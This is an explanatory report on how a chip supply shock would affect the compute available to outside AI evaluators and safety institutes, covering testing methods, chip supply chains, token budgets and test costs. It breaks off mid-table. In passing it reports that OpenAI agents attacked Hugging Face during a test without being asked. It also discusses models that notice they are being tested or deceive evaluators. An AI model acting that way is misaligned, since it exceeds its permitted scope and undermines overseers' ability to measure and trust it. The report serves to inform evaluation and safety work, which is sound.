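# Computing power for AI evaluators and safety institutes during a chip supply shock

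## What evaluators use computing power for, and what a chip supply shock is

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. They test their models before release, and so do evaluators, meaning government institutes, university researchers and private auditors outside the company. Developers and evaluators both depend on computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised AI chips in data centres. A frontier project takes tens to hundreds of thousands of these chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Evaluators work with a small fraction of that. A sudden fall in deliveries of new chips would affect both groups, though not necessarily to the same degree.

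The government institutes include the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the standards agency NIST. Academic groups test models as part of their research. Third-party auditors, such as METR and Apollo Research, are private organisations, some of them non-profit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. When a developer gives more access, it usually does so under one-off contracts whose terms seldom become public, and it has considerable say over when the test happens, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators and so have an interest in wider access.

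The measurement gap is the difference between what frontier models can do and what evaluators can establish about them. For example, a model might be able to break into a well-defended company network if given a week, but the longest trial an evaluator can pay for might be an afternoon. The evaluator would correctly report that no break-in occurred, even though the model could do it with more time. The gap widens when models improve faster than tests do. If models stop improving for a while, it can narrow even without more testing.

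### What each kind of test runs on

An evaluation, in the narrow sense, is a set of tasks with a score. The evaluator gives the model a task, such as a programming problem or a simulated computer network to attack, lets it work, and scores the result. Because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, each task needs several attempts. Nearly all the compute goes to inference (running a trained model) rather than training. Models read and write text in tokens (word pieces), so the total used is roughly the number of tasks, times the attempts at each, times the tokens per attempt. A hundred tasks with ten attempts of a million tokens each come to a billion tokens. Evaluators cap the tokens per attempt with a token budget, which limits how much text the model may process and produce, and this cap can change the score.

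Red-teaming is an attack on a model's safeguards. Testers look for inputs that get the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as helping with a weapon. Some testers write these inputs by hand. Others have a second model generate thousands of them, which takes computing power for inference on both the attacking model and the target.

Evaluators can do much of this work through the developer's interface. They send text over the internet, the developer's chips process it, and an answer comes back. This is called black-box access because the tester sees only the inputs and outputs. An evaluator working this way needs money or free credits, and permission to send enough requests, but hardly any chips of its own.

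Interpretability researchers, by contrast, study a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing an input) to work out how it arrives at an answer. They might look for an internal signal that the model has recognised that it is being tested. This requires white-box access, so either the developer lets the researchers work on its systems or they load a copy of the model onto chips they control. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers need ten of them just to hold the model. Running those ten for a day uses 240 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour).

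Safeguard-removal tests need more hardware. The evaluator tries to remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small set of data) to find out what it would do if someone stole or downloaded the weights. Full fine-tuning takes several times the memory of inference, because the chips must also hold the corrections to each weight and a running record of past corrections. Other methods need less memory because they adjust only a small set of added weights. Some developers sell fine-tuning through their interfaces, but they decide what data to accept, which limits how far an outside evaluator can go in removing the safeguards.

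### Where AI chips come from

An AI chip combines three parts that are made separately, according to Epoch AI. Logic dies do the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory feed them data, and advanced packaging joins the two. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, whoever designed them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

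Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of these markets with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A market with a single supplier scores 10,000, and US authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Lithography for leading-edge chips scores 10,000. Advanced packaging, where one firm does close to 90% of the work, scores 8,100, and high-bandwidth memory scores 4,174. Cloud computing, which gets far more attention from regulators, scores 1,410. Akimitsu argues that a price rise in an upstream input barely alters the cost of the finished product, so the real danger is losing the input altogether. That seems right for gallium, a metal produced almost entirely in one country. It fits high-bandwidth memory less well, because memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip and a jump in its price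 does reach the buyer.

Chip production is also geographically concentrated. Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's high-end chips, according to Mickle's New York Times investigation, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for monitoring chip production, notes that most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process that probably only two or three plants can run. New plants abroad help only if every production step has a second site. Nvidia's first US-made AI chip, which came out of TSMC's Arizona factory in October 2025, still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

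### What could cut deliveries, and for how long

A chip supply shock is a sudden fall in deliveries of AI chips, or of a part they need, whatever the cause. The cause can last anywhere from a night to a decade.

The record on earthquakes is fairly reassuring. After the magnitude 7.4 quake of April 2024, TSMC recovered over 70% of its plants' tools within 10 hours (Fortune, 2024). Spoiled wafers can cause longer delays than broken machines, because a wafer, the silicon disc that chips are cut from, spends months in the plant. The January 2025 quake may have affected up to 20,000 unfinished wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers*. sanxiyn (2023), a LessWrong forum user, used a 2016 quake to work out rough bounds on the delay: up to 50 days for a third of TSMC's capacity in a typical bad case, and about 100 days if every wafer in process were lost.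 These are one person's estimates, but nothing since has exceeded them. After another quake, the market research firm TrendForce reported that the industry expected near-full output within days and little effect on the year's total.

The loss of a raw material can last much longer, and helium is a current case. Chipmakers use it to carry heat away from chips during manufacture, and Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) found no affordable substitute. In February 2026 the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, during the war with Iran, trapped about a third of the world's supply. In March Iranian strikes hit Ras Laffan, the Qatari complex that produces helium. Qatar said full operation was at least three years away, and the spot price has tripled since the war began, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. A helium consultant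 estimated in a Tom's Hardware report that chipmakers can store about six weeks' worth. South Korea, home of two of the three big memory makers, got 64.7% of its helium imports from Qatar in 2025.

Memory plants show little sign of the trouble that those figures led one to expect by the summer. Ten weeks in, TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, a semiconductor newsletter, reported hardly any effect and pointed out that TSMC recovers 80 to 90% of the helium it uses. In November a chemist interviewed by Marketplace had heard of no chip company shutting a plant, though one US manufacturer said that a supplier had restricted its allocations. The chemist's account is weak evidence by itself, but AI chip deliveries were also still rising in the third quarter. If helium did run short, chipmakers might have to prioritize AI chips over less profitable products, according to a Bloomberg Economics analyst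 cited by Tom's Hardware. So an outage that lasts for years need not cause a chip shock if stores, recycling and other suppliers can cover the shortfall.

Governments can stop deliveries too. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, tightening and loosening the rules several times. For Chinese buyers this amounts to a supply shock with no end date, partly offset by domestic production and smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips had supplied roughly a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2025. China could similarly restrict gallium supplies by refusing export licences.

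The most serious case is a conflict over Taiwan. Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes one scenario in which China quarantines the island's main ports for several weeks, and another in which an invasion fails after several months. Bloomberg Economics, in an analysis carried by The Columbian, estimated that output of advanced electronics would fall by 60% under a blockade and by 85% in a war that also disrupted South Korean production. Those figures are based on the assumption that output falls in proportion to the supply of chips, and they are not specific to AI chips.

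Fighting might end within months, but destroyed chip factories would take years to replace. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the time to build a chip plant at three to five years. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts it at two to four years, and sometimes longer. Both ranges describe ordinary construction, with TSMC's engineers and suppliers available.

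### A supply shock is not the same as a shortage

A chip supply shock is a fall in chip deliveries. Buyers can also run short when deliveries rise but demand rises faster, and the 2026 shortage is demand-driven in this way. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Its *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

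Prices rise in both a demand-driven shortage and a supply shock, so the two are easy to confuse. In a demand-driven shortage, most large buyers still end the year with more compute than they had at the start, and they compete for shares of the growth. If deliveries stop completely, there is no growth to share, and a buyer can expand only by taking over chips that someone else was using.

### Stock and flow

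The chips already running in data centres are the installed stock, and deliveries are the flow that adds to it. When deliveries stop, the installed chips keep working and the models already on them keep running. The first effect of a supply shock is therefore that computing power stops growing.

Take an installed stock of 100 units that its owners expected to double every six months, and suppose that deliveries stop completely.

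| Months since deliveries stopped | Planned stock | Actual stock | Actual as a share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 6 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 12 | 400 | 100 | 25% |

After a year, the owners still have all the computing power they started with, but this is only a quarter of what they had planned to have by then. In general, if the halt lasts $t$ months and the planned doubling time is $d$ months, they have $2^{-t/d}$ of the planned amount.

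Doubling every six months is somewhat faster than the world's recent pace and about the same as one leading developer's. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year. If both had planned to keep growing at those rates, a twelve-month halt would leave the world with a third of its planned compute and OpenAI with a quarter, so buyers that planned to grow faster would fall further below their plans.

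The world's stock of computing power can still grow during a partial shock. If it was due to triple from 100 to 300 units and deliveries were half the planned amount, it would double to 200 units, a third below plan.

Wear would barely shrink the stock during a supply halt of a few months. If the stock tripled in a year, about two-thirds of its capacity is less than a year old, and AI chips last for several years. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, and chips stay in wide use for other work after that. A halt of four or five years, which the loss of Taiwan's factories might cause, would shrink the stock severely.

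Prices rise much sooner. Demand for compute keeps growing while the stock does not, so the rent on existing chips goes up until some users drop out. Rents already rose under the milder pressure of 2026. CNAS reports that an hour on an H100, a chip from 2023, costs more than it did several years ago, even though better chips have come out since. A user on a long contract avoids the increase until the contract ends, and OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute that way, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. An interpretability group that rents by the hour would pay the new rate immediately. An evaluator that tests through a developer's interface uses part of that developer's installed stock, so it would face a higher price per token or a lower limit on requests.

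## Three views of what a shortage would do to independent testing

Nobody seems to have published an argument about what a chip supply shock would do to evaluators in particular, so the three views here are inferred from arguments about related matters. Arguments about the rising cost of evaluation suggest that a shortage might widen the measurement gap, because evaluators would lose computing power sooner than developers. Arguments about the merits of deliberately slowing AI down suggest that it might narrow the gap, because the frontier would slow while testers caught up. Arguments about the terms on which developers let outsiders in suggest that it might matter little, because evaluators run into other limits before they run out of compute.

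### The case that the gap would widen

Owned data centres and long contracts would shield frontier developers from a rise in rents, at least for a while. Many evaluators buy computing power by the hour or by the token, and would pay the new price almost at once. For example, a university group with a $100,000 grant can rent chips for 40,000 GPU-hours at $2.50 an hour. If the rent doubles, it can buy only 20,000 hours for the same work, and the next grant may be a year away.

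*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) comes closest to a published statement of this view. It is a community article on the site of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it promotes a shared format for test results from the EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on evaluation methods. The article calls the cost of evaluation an "accountability barrier". It argues that academic groups, safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they run out of technical ability when they test agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools. One evaluation on PaperBench, which measures whether an agent can reproduce published AI research, costs about $9,500, and a sound comparison needs several. If only developers can afford reliable results on the most expensive tests, the companies that build AI systems will also be their judges, and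 outside checks will be partial or absent unless someone else pays for them.

An evaluator with a shrinking budget can't easily economise, either. Researchers found that they could drop nearly all the questions from older question-and-answer tests and still rank the models in much the same order. According to the Hugging Face article, agent tests allow far smaller savings because a single task can involve many steps and its result varies from run to run.

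The article appeared in April 2026, when chip deliveries were growing quickly. If evaluators were already dropping out then, a fall in deliveries should cause more to drop out. A severe shortage could also make the obvious remedy, a subsidy, less effective. If cloud companies served their largest customers first, the university group might find no chips for sale even with a bigger grant.

One weak point in this case is that the article groups together evaluators with very different means, and its claim that cost is a barrier is most convincing for academics. A $9,500 bill is serious for a graduate student but small for a government. The article itself reports that UK AISI recently let agents run for millions of steps to study how results change with more inference, which suggests that the institute hasn't hit its budget limit.

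The other weak point is that the gap widens only if developers keep improving their models during the shortage. They might do this with better training methods or by moving chips from paying customers to research. Long contracts protect a developer's existing compute but don't provide the additional compute it was counting on.

### The case that the gap would narrow

Testing takes time as well as compute. Someone has to design the tasks, work out what a score means in practice, train staff, and write rules on what a developer must do when a model fails. A shortage that slowed the development of frontier models would give this work a chance to catch up.

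Results would also stay current for longer. If a developer releases a new model every three months and a thorough outside study takes two months, the findings describe the newest model for only one month. If a shortage lengthened the interval between releases to nine months, the same study would describe the newest model for seven months.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the fullest recent argument for using extra time this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that they have time to make the models safe and outside evaluators have time to confirm it. His first reason is that AI has begun to speed up its own development, which he calls recursive self-improvement. His second is that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. He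 worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists testing and evaluation among the uses he proposes for the time gained, along with interpretability and more careful operations.

Amodei also addresses the standard objection to slowing down, that nobody would know what to do with the time. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, called in an open letter for a pause on giant AI experiments. Amodei thinks the idea made "little sense back then". Models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show these behaviours. He believes that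 if developers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment (getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend), they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His argument is mainly about alignment, but it seems to apply to testing too, since an evaluator can hardly check a test for deception against models that never deceive. If so, extra time from a chip shock would be more useful now than it would have been in 2023.

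Some proposals would give outside testers a central role in a slowdown. *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, describes several kinds of limit on developers. The group's best guess is that the ideal limit would be a cap on risk, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, enforced by a network of third-party assessors. It says this would need more preparation time than the other options. A long shortage could provide that time if someone used it to train the assessors.

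One advantage of a chip shock over a voluntary slowdown is that it requires no agreement and little trust. Anthropic says it delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, but *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. Outsiders could verify stopped deliveries much more easily. The stoppage would also affect competing developers at the same time, at least those that buy from the same factories.

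Even so, Amodei's argument supports a chip shock less than it seems to. He doesn't want development to stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), his follow-up in November, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He does favour one deliberate chip shortage, through US restrictions on sales to China. The Indian Express reports that he thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits later. That argument is about bargaining power and doesn't settle how scarcity would affect testing.

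A developer that slows down by choice also keeps its chips and can use them for safety work. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones, and according to Tech Trenches the rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety. A chip shock would affect safety work too, because safety teams and outside evaluators would have to compete with everyone else for the same chips.

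A slowdown caused by a supply shock would end when deliveries resumed, regardless of test results, and evaluators wouldn't know in advance how long they had. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal from the research institute GovAI, instead ties pauses to test results, and developers resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds. The proposal has four versions: developers pause voluntarily under public pressure; they agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions; a single auditor tests several companies' models, and all the companies pause if any model fails; or the law requires both the tests and the pause.

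It is also unclear how much a shortage would slow frontier AI development. Amodei attributes the recent acceleration mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Much of that work can run on chips that developers already have. Experiments need compute, so a halt in chip deliveries would presumably slow research somewhat, but less than if progress came only from building larger data centres.

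In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project argues that Amodei asks for too little. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years, and that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Better testing is a more modest goal, so evaluators might get a good deal done in a year. But a typical earthquake would give them almost no extra time, and the destruction of Taiwan's factories is the clearest case of a shock that could slow AI development for as long as Lifland has in mind.

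### The case that compute is secondary

Lawrence Chan, who used to work at the third-party evaluator METR, thinks the underlying problem is instead that companies give evaluators access to their unreleased models voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. He considers short testing periods, limited access and expensive tests all "downstream of this problem".

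UK AISI, for example, had three working days to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release in February 2026, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which collects such figures from developers' own reports. Ten times as many chips of its own would not have given the institute more time.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts what evaluators need from developers into three categories: access to the model, from black-box to white-box; information, such as what data the developer used for training and what its own tests found; and time. The paper argues that evaluators often get too little of all three and may therefore miss a dangerous capability. For example, outsiders who can test only the public version of a model may not see what it can do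 without its safeguards. Compute isn't one of the categories, although the paper doesn't claim that it is unimportant.

More compute also wouldn't help much with a model that notices it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) explains that a main way to detect this is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Evaluators can do so only when the developer lets them. Without that access, running the test more times only measures more precisely how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

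Evaluators lack more than computing power. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that for a harder cybersecurity test he would have to buy details of still-secret software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Trust is also scarce. The notes to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast episode on Amodei's proposal, refer to "METR's monopoly on trust" in a discussion of who would get to work inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give embedded evaluators the kind of access that employees have. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary on Amodei's follow-up, welcomes the promise but finds that the companies are holding back some access to protect their intellectual property.

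This makes a good case that access matters most in ordinary times, but access and compute may not be separate problems. Axios reports that testers often share a single connection to a model, with a usage cap that they soon reach. The cap restricts access, but it also rations the developer's chips. Charnock and colleagues note that such caps can keep evaluators from running enough tests for a statistically meaningful result. An evaluator given three days with a model can learn a lot more if the cap is high.

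Chan's point is partly that a developer that wanted a thorough outside test could supply the compute from its own stock. But the developer can't sell that compute to customers or use it for research, and in a shortage this is a bigger sacrifice. Developers might then stop supplying compute just when evaluators could least afford to buy their own. So compute could be a secondary limit on testing in an ordinary year and still become the main one during a supply shock.

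### What the disagreement turns on

Whether the gap between developers and evaluators widens or narrows depends on which group a shortage slows more. The claim that compute is secondary has the odd implication that a shortage would help evaluators, because if they don't depend on compute, any slowdown at the frontier narrows the gap. This would not hold if developers responded to the shortage by cutting evaluators' access.

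The effect of a shortage on independent testing depends largely on how much compute a sound test needs. Evaluators can tolerate a steep rise in prices if a modest amount of compute finds most of what matters, but if each new generation of models takes more compute to test, the same rise will cause them to miss dangerous capabilities.

The effect of a shortage on independent testing also depends on how sellers allocate chips. They might honour existing contracts, auction what is left, or follow government orders. An evaluator would do badly in an auction but could do well if the government gave testing priority.

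The effect of a shortage on an evaluator would depend on how it gets its computing power. A laboratory with its own machines could continue for years, while a group that rents by the hour might have to stop within weeks. An auditor that relies on free credits from a developer is protected from the rental market as long as the developer keeps providing them.

The effect of a shortage on an evaluator depends both on how much compute it loses and on whether compute is what limits its work. A team that spends most of its time waiting for permission to test could lose half its chips with little effect, while the same loss would immediately slow a team that has good access to models and a long queue of unfinished runs.

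The hopeful case depends most on how much developers would slow down. They could choose to serve fewer customers and keep training new models on the chips they already had.

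## How much computing power a sound test needs, and what a smaller budget hides

When an evaluator reports that a model solved 40% of a set of tasks, the figure applies to the token budget the evaluator chose. With more tokens per attempt, the same model might have solved 55%. A capability curve plots the success rate against the token budget, and a published score is usually a single point on it. The more steeply the curve is still rising at the budgets evaluators can afford, the more of the model's capability a rise in the price of compute would hide.

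### How a capability curve arises

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) defines what a test measures as a model's expected success rate under a particular protocol, given the tasks, the information the model can see, its environment, the software that runs it and the budget. By this definition, a score describes the whole set-up, not just the model.

Evaluators don't need a separate experiment for every budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AISI paper, let each attempt run to a high limit and noted how many tokens it had used when it first reached its final score. If attempt $i$ earned the score $s_i$ after $\kappa_i$ tokens, its score at a budget of $t$ tokens is

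$$S_i(t) = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } \kappa_i \le t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the capability curve is the average of $S_i(t)$ over all attempts. Suppose an evaluator makes four attempts, of which one succeeds after 1 million tokens, one after 6 million, one after 30 million and one never. The score is then 25% at a budget of 2 million tokens, 50% at 10 million and 75% at 50 million.

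The success rate on a large set of tasks usually rises smoothly as the token budget grows, even though success on a single task doesn't. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) explains that successful attempts at the same task tend to use similar numbers of tokens, so success on that task climbs from almost nothing to its maximum over a narrow range of budgets. The tasks in a benchmark, or standard set of tasks, need many different budgets, so each increase brings a few more of them within reach.

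In agent tests, the score often rises in a nearly straight line when the budget is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. Going from 5 million to 10 million tokens raises the score about as much as going from 25 million to 50 million, although the second increase takes five times as many additional tokens. On the straight part of the curve, halving the budget likewise lowers the score by about the same number of points, whatever the starting budget.

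A test budget is large enough when increasing it would raise the score little or not at all. In a note on ways to measure ability, METR (2026) treats the score as a function of the money, time or tokens the agent uses. If that function is nearly flat, one score at a reasonable budget is enough, but if it is still rising, readers need to know how fast. Readers often can't find this out from published sources. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 such sources on the benchmarks they studied, including developers' own reports, and 42 gave no token limit.

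### What larger budgets have revealed

Until late 2025, a bigger token budget seldom changed the result of a hacking test by much. Models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake, so the extra tokens didn't help. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, found that this was no longer true of the newest models.

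UK AISI and Irregular each ran part of their own private set of hacking tasks on models released before and during November 2025. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, in each of which the agent acts and sees the result. Both used compaction, in which software replaces the earlier part of a long attempt with a summary so that the model can continue past the amount of text it can hold at once. The newer models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those typical in the field, while the older ones gained less. The models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so evaluators who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models.

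The study covered only hacking. AISI also warns that it made enough attempts to show that success rises with the budget, but too few to measure the true success rates precisely. Its July follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, covers seven benchmarks in cybersecurity, software, mathematics, academic knowledge and medicine. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. Raising it to 5 million improved performance by about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget.

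McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five main benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. For two cyber benchmarks, they used earlier UK AISI runs on an overlapping group of models, which brings the total number of models to twelve. Their caps ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. For the five main benchmarks, they also estimated the budget that published tests normally use and measured how much a model improves with a larger one.

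| Benchmark | Usual published budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

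The software gains here are far smaller than the 25% in the July report because the July figure starts from 1 million tokens, while the table starts from the top of the range that published tests use. An evaluator that already allows 7 million tokens on TerminalBench would gain little from 10 million, but would lose a lot if a shortage pushed it down to 1 million. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain. The paper gives a gain of 11.7 points, plus or minus 11.0, from a sample of only twelve problems.

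Some of the gains depend on generous rules. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and one correct answer was enough. In half of the attempts, the model learned whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. These rules seem realistic for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked and needs only one success. They are less realistic for someone who wants medical advice and can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

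Newer models benefit more from a larger token budget, most clearly on hacking tasks. McFadyen and colleagues ranked ten models on these tasks by release date and by how much they gained from each tenfold increase in tokens, and the two rankings were almost identical. The newer models led mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved tasks more reliably. Their savings in tokens varied more across benchmarks. All ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens, and AISI reports that the latest ones scored even higher at 100 million or more.

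### Why long tasks need large budgets

The tokens an agent needs depend on the length of the task. AISI compared how long each of 289 tasks would take a skilled person with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. METR supplied 211 of the tasks, all in software, and the other 78 came from UK AISI's hacking set. The relation is roughly a power law,

$$\text{tokens needed} \propto (\text{human time})^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

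so a task that takes a person twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. A 40-hour task needs 13 to 40 times as many as a one-hour task. Because the data use the cheapest success on each task, the trend can't just reflect wasteful attempts. They leave out tasks that no agent has solved, though, and some of those might need far more.

UK AISI says, as an illustration, that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. That increase is much steeper than AISI's own exponent, which implies at most 60 times as many tokens for an hour as for a minute, so the examples are best read as rough. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning, found that tasks that take humans ten times as long used about 15 times as many reasoning tokens, which is somewhat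 steeper than AISI's exponent.

A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a cap of 10 million would have seen every model fail and could have wrongly concluded that none could complete the attack.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that agents might use more tokens because they take on longer tasks, or because they use more on tasks of the same length. The difference matters to evaluators because they might be able to skip extra attempts at a short task without missing much, but a long task needs a minimum amount of compute.

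A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Testing with a smaller token budget can make this horizon look much shorter. For the best current models on UK AISI's hacking tasks, the horizon at an 80% success rate is about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

The budget also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, using 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. The two figures cover different periods, so they can't be combined to get a reliable new doubling time. An evaluator limited to the smaller budget would underestimate both what models can do now and how soon they will be able to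 do more.

### What tests cost in money

Most tests cost much less than readers might expect from these token counts. At UK AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average hacking attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular's attempts cost from under $1 on easy tasks to nearly $100 on a few hard ones. The 50-million-token limit also counts text that the agent rereads at each step, and developers often charge much less for repeated text.

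The cyber set in McFadyen and colleagues' paper has 71 tasks, each attempted five times. At $10 per attempt, running the full set would cost about $3,550 per model and cover only one kind of risk. The longest tasks cost far more. In MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing software from scratch, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. If 50 million tokens cost up to $60, a billion would cost up to $1,200, and ten attempts at that one task would cost up to $12,000.

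The Hugging Face article on evaluation costs collects figures for other benchmarks.

| Test | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | One agent on general-assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent in 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent reproducing 20 research papers | about $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) | Nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 attempts | about $40,000 |
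| HAL with eight repeats | The same models and benchmarks | about $320,000 |

HAL's attempts cost less than $2 each on average, so nearly all of its total cost comes from the number of attempts. PaperBench is expensive because each attempt is long. The agent uses about $400 worth of tokens per paper, and the model that grades its work costs another $66.

In some of these tests the agent must train models, which takes chips as well as tokens. One pass through MLE-Bench uses 1,800 GPU-hours. RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research-engineering problems, uses between 56 and 336 hours on H100 chips. Access to a model through its developer's interface doesn't supply those chips, and an evaluator that shortened the training runs would be running a different test.

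The cost of a test also depends heavily on the model being tested. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, paid about $4,800 to run its main set of benchmarks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got the same score at a medium setting for about $1,200, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got it for about $900. A customer could switch to a cheaper model, but an evaluator that needs to know what Claude Opus 4.7 can do has to pay to run it.

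Cost limits testing budgets even without a shortage. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, joelbkr, a blogger at METR, gives the example of WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems. Each problem would take a person a few hours, which is hundreds of dollars' worth of work, but agents spend at most a few dollars per attempt. On PaperBench, human experts did about twice as well as the best agent, but they had four times as long. joelbkr doesn't blame the people who built these benchmarks, since repeated attempts get expensive, but thinks the scores understate what models can do.

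METR had a similar surprise with RE-Bench. Its researchers were confident that the problems were far too hard for the models of the time and that scores would soon level off as they allowed more attempts, but the scores kept rising. Although this is only one benchmark, it suggests that experts can be wrong about when scores will level off. An evaluator short of compute would have to rely on such guesses more often.

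### A worked example: the price of compute triples

UK AISI's two horizon figures allow a rough estimate of what a price rise would hide. Between 2.5 million and 50 million tokens the budget grows 20 times and the measured horizon 7 times. If the horizon $H$ follows a power law between those points, the exponent is

$$\frac{\ln 7}{\ln 20} \approx 0.65, \qquad \text{so} \qquad H(B) \approx 14 \text{ hours} \times \left(\frac{B}{50 \text{ million}}\right)^{0.65}$$

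where $B$ is the token budget per attempt. Suppose that an evaluator has a fixed sum of money, keeps the same number of tasks and attempts, and can just afford 50 million tokens per attempt. If the price per token triples, it can afford 16.7 million, and the measured horizon falls from 14 hours to about 7. The model hasn't changed.

| Price per token | Tokens per attempt | Measured 80% horizon |
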